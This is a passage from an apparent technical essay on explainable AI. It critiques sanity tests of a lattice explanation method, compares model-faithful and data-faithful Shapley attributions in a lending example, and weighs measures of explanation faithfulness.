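$$-F_0 + 2F_1^2 - 3F_2^3 + 4F_3^4 > 0,$$

and class 0 otherwise. They built the lattice from all $11^4 = 14{,}641$ combinations of values and explained one record, (−5, −5, 4, −2). Its sum is 5 + 50 − 192 + 64 = −73, so the model predicts class 0. The explanation is that $F_2 = 4$ and $F_3 = -2$ together lead to class 0. This is correct, because no values of $F_0$ and $F_1$ could make the sum positive.

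| Test | What they did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation invariance | Divided the sum by 10 | Same explanation |
| Input transformation invariance | Ran no separate test | "Naturally proven" |
| Sensitivity to model parameters | Reversed the sign of every term | Different explanation |
| Sensitivity to the relation between model and outcome | Ran no separate test | "Naturally proven" |

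Dividing the sum by 10 doesn't change any predicted class. The lattice method uses only the predicted classes and has no random element, so it had to give the same explanation.

Reversing the signs is a poor substitute for randomising the parameters. It swaps the two classes for every record except those whose sum is exactly zero, and leaves the relative importance of the attributes unchanged. The new explanation has the same two attributes and confidence figures as the old one, with 0 and 1 exchanged. An explainer that always printed the predicted class followed by "because of $F_0$" would pass both of Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah's tests.

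On input transformations, they argue that the explanation lists changes to the record that leave its class unchanged, which is a fact about the model. A real test would express the same data differently, perhaps by numbering the values from 0 to 10, and check that the explanation stayed equivalent. The lattice would probably pass, because it treats the values as labels. For the relation between model and outcome, they rely on the sign reversal again. Adebayo and colleagues test this relation by training on shuffled labels, which is impossible with a formula that nobody trained.

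Passing these tests shows that the explanation depends on the model's outputs, which rules out something like an edge detector, but it doesn't show that the explanation names the attributes the model uses. The rules for this polynomial seem correct, but the lattice contained every combination of values, so no attributes were correlated. In the Zoo test, the lattice contained only real animals, which is why the explanation credited legs.

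A harder test would use only real records and two models that predict the same class for every record but use different attributes. A faithful method should explain the two models differently. The lattice method could not, at the cutoff of 1 that Venkatsubramaniam and Baruah used for the Zoo data, because it would receive the same predicted classes from both models.

### Credit for an attribute the model ignores

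Researchers disagree about whether crediting such an attribute is always a mistake. Chen and colleagues describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data.

Suppose the lender's model scores applicants by income alone. The score is the number of standard deviations by which an applicant's income, $x_1$, is above or below average. Savings, $x_2$, on the same kind of scale, have a correlation of 0.8 with income, and the relation is a straight line. If SHAP fills in absent attributes independently, income gets all the credit. If it respects the correlation, knowing only an applicant's savings gives an expected score of $0.8x_2$. The Shapley formula then gives

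$$\phi_{\text{savings}} = \tfrac12(0.8x_2 - 0) + \tfrac12(x_1 - x_1) = 0.4x_2, \qquad \phi_{\text{income}} = x_1 - 0.4x_2.$$

Here are the results for two applicants whose incomes are both one standard deviation below average:

| Savings | Independent: income | Independent: savings | Correlated: income | Correlated: savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below average | −1 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
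| 2 standard deviations below average | −1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

The model gives both applicants a score of −1 and does not take their savings as an input. Yet when the calculation accounts for the correlation, the applicants' explanations differ, and savings get four times as much credit as income for the applicant with less saved. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two approaches agree when attributes are independent and generally differ otherwise.

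The strongest argument for being faithful to the model comes from the case of a refused applicant who wants to know what to change. If the model ignores savings, increasing hers would not help. The law can also require this kind of accuracy. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons, and official guidance says that these must describe the "factors actually considered or scored", so the lender could not name savings as a reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) treats this as a legal requirement of faithfulness.

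An explanation that is true to the data is easiest to justify when the investigation is about something other than the model's own calculations, such as an audit for redlining, where Mase and colleagues consider cohort Shapley useful. They add that when two attributes are nearly identical, training may make the model rely on either one almost arbitrarily, so an explanation that is true to the model can be unpredictable. Cohort Shapley gives identical attributes equal credit.

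Scientists looking for the genes behind a drug response have a similar reason to spread credit among correlated attributes. But Chen and colleagues found that these scientists can also do this by training a model that spreads its weights among correlated genes. Explaining that model without accounting for correlations identified the right genes about as well as a correlation-based explanation of the original model. Training the new model took seconds, while preparing the correlation-based calculation for the original took six hours.

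Another argument for using real data is that a model's outputs on unrealistic inputs may be arbitrary. Björklund and colleagues illustrate this with records that lie in two separate bands. Two models classify all the records equally well but behave differently in the empty space between the bands, so an explainer that samples there gives different explanations for the two models. Their method, SLISE, uses only real records. It looks for a linear model that passes exactly through the explained instance and matches the black box, within a chosen tolerance, on as many other records as possible. SLISE selects those records at step 3, because the selection depends on the model's outputs.

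SLISE would give the same explanation for any two models that agree on all the real records, so the two-model bound applies to it. This may not matter to someone who will only use the model on similar records, but it matters to an applicant who plans to change one attribute, because the change could move her application into a region with no real records.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third answer, in which the credit depends on why the attributes are correlated. It replaces the expected score given an applicant's savings with the expected score if somebody set her savings to that level. If income and savings are correlated only because both depend on education, setting savings would not change income, and savings get no credit. If interest on savings raises income, savings get some credit. The analyst therefore needs to know why the attributes are correlated, and can seldom learn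 this from the dataset alone.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two kinds of value controversial, and compares them in an auditing tool on four tasks from US census data. It makes sense for the lender's analyst to compute both. If an attribute gets no credit when filled in independently but a lot when the calculation respects correlations, the model may be using it indirectly through other attributes. She can then investigate that possibility without telling applicants that the model uses the attribute. With either kind of value, a biased choice of background data can distort an audit.

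### What each measure of faithfulness can miss

People who agree that an explanation should be faithful to the model still have to decide how to measure faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues express eight existing measures in a common form and show that some of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this mainly to the measures being based on different interpretations of what an explanation claims. For example, naming income as the reason for a refusal could mean that income is enough to cause the refusal, or that the refusal depends on income.

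Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two measures of faithfulness, can give the same explanation opposite scores. Suppose the lender's model refuses anyone who earns less than 30,000 or has a debt ratio above 40%, and the explanation for refusing an applicant who earns 25,000 and has a debt ratio of 45% is "low income". The analyst compares him with a reference applicant who earns 50,000 and has a debt ratio of 20%. If she replaces only his debt ratio with the reference applicant's, the model still refuses him, so the explanation has perfect sufficiency. If she replaces only his income, the model also refuses him, so the explanation scores zero on comprehensiveness, which measures how far the model's output falls without the feature.

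Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measure of faithfulness should depend on how the explanation will be used. They examine a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, that groups related attributes and compares each refused applicant with one approved profile. It then gives the groups with the largest Shapley values as the reasons for refusal. Choosing reasons this way is equivalent to maximising one measure of faithfulness, so a bank that adopts the procedure also adopts that measure. Official guidance describes two acceptable comparisons, one with applicants who only just passed and one with all applicants. These could produce different reasons, so the law does not settle every choice.

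Measures that replace attributes can also penalize an explanation for the model's faults. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. In one of his examples, LIME correctly identifies a bird's body as important to an image classifier, but gets a bad score because the classifier still predicts a bird when the evaluator hides the body. The fault may lie with the classifier, since the altered image is unlike any it learned from. He prefers to test explainers on simple models whose correct explanations are known, although success there may not carry over to complex models.

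The table compares these measures with the others that researchers have used to evaluate selections and explanations:

| Measure | What the analyst compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on unseen records | The explanation's predictions and the model's | Rare failures, and which of several correlated attributes the model uses |
| Approximation error | The explanation and a reference computed from more data | Any mistake in the reference itself |
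| Calibration distance | The calibration errors of a surrogate and the model | Disagreements about individual records |
| Stability | Repeated explanations of one prediction | A mistake that every run repeats |
| Replacing attributes | The model's outputs before and after | Attributes that can stand in for each other, and odd answers to unrealistic records |
| Model randomisation | Explanations of a trained and a randomised model | Wrong attributes, if they change with the model |

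Calibration distance, used in the Guided-LIME experiments, is the weakest of these measures, because a surrogate and a model can have identical calibration errors while disagreeing about most applicants. Stability is useful but is a different property from faithfulness. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, measures them separately, using infidelity for faithfulness and sensitivity for robustness. An explanation computed from the data alone is perfectly stable if the analyst fixes the data and any random choices. Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP explanations with k-means backgrounds can also be very consistent but still far from the full-data reference.

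An explanation can do well on several of these measures and still be wrong. Suppose again that low incomes and four credit cards always occur together, that the lender's model uses only income, and that the explanation is "four credit cards, therefore refused". The rule agrees with the model on every unseen record from the same population. A reference computed by the same method from more data would contain the same rule, so the approximation error is zero. A surrogate that follows the rule with the model's own confidence has the same calibration error as the model, and every run gives the same result. The rule also passes the randomisation test, because it would disappear if the analyst randomised the model. To find the mistake, she has to change four cards to two in a few refused applications, leave the incomes unchanged, and query the model again.
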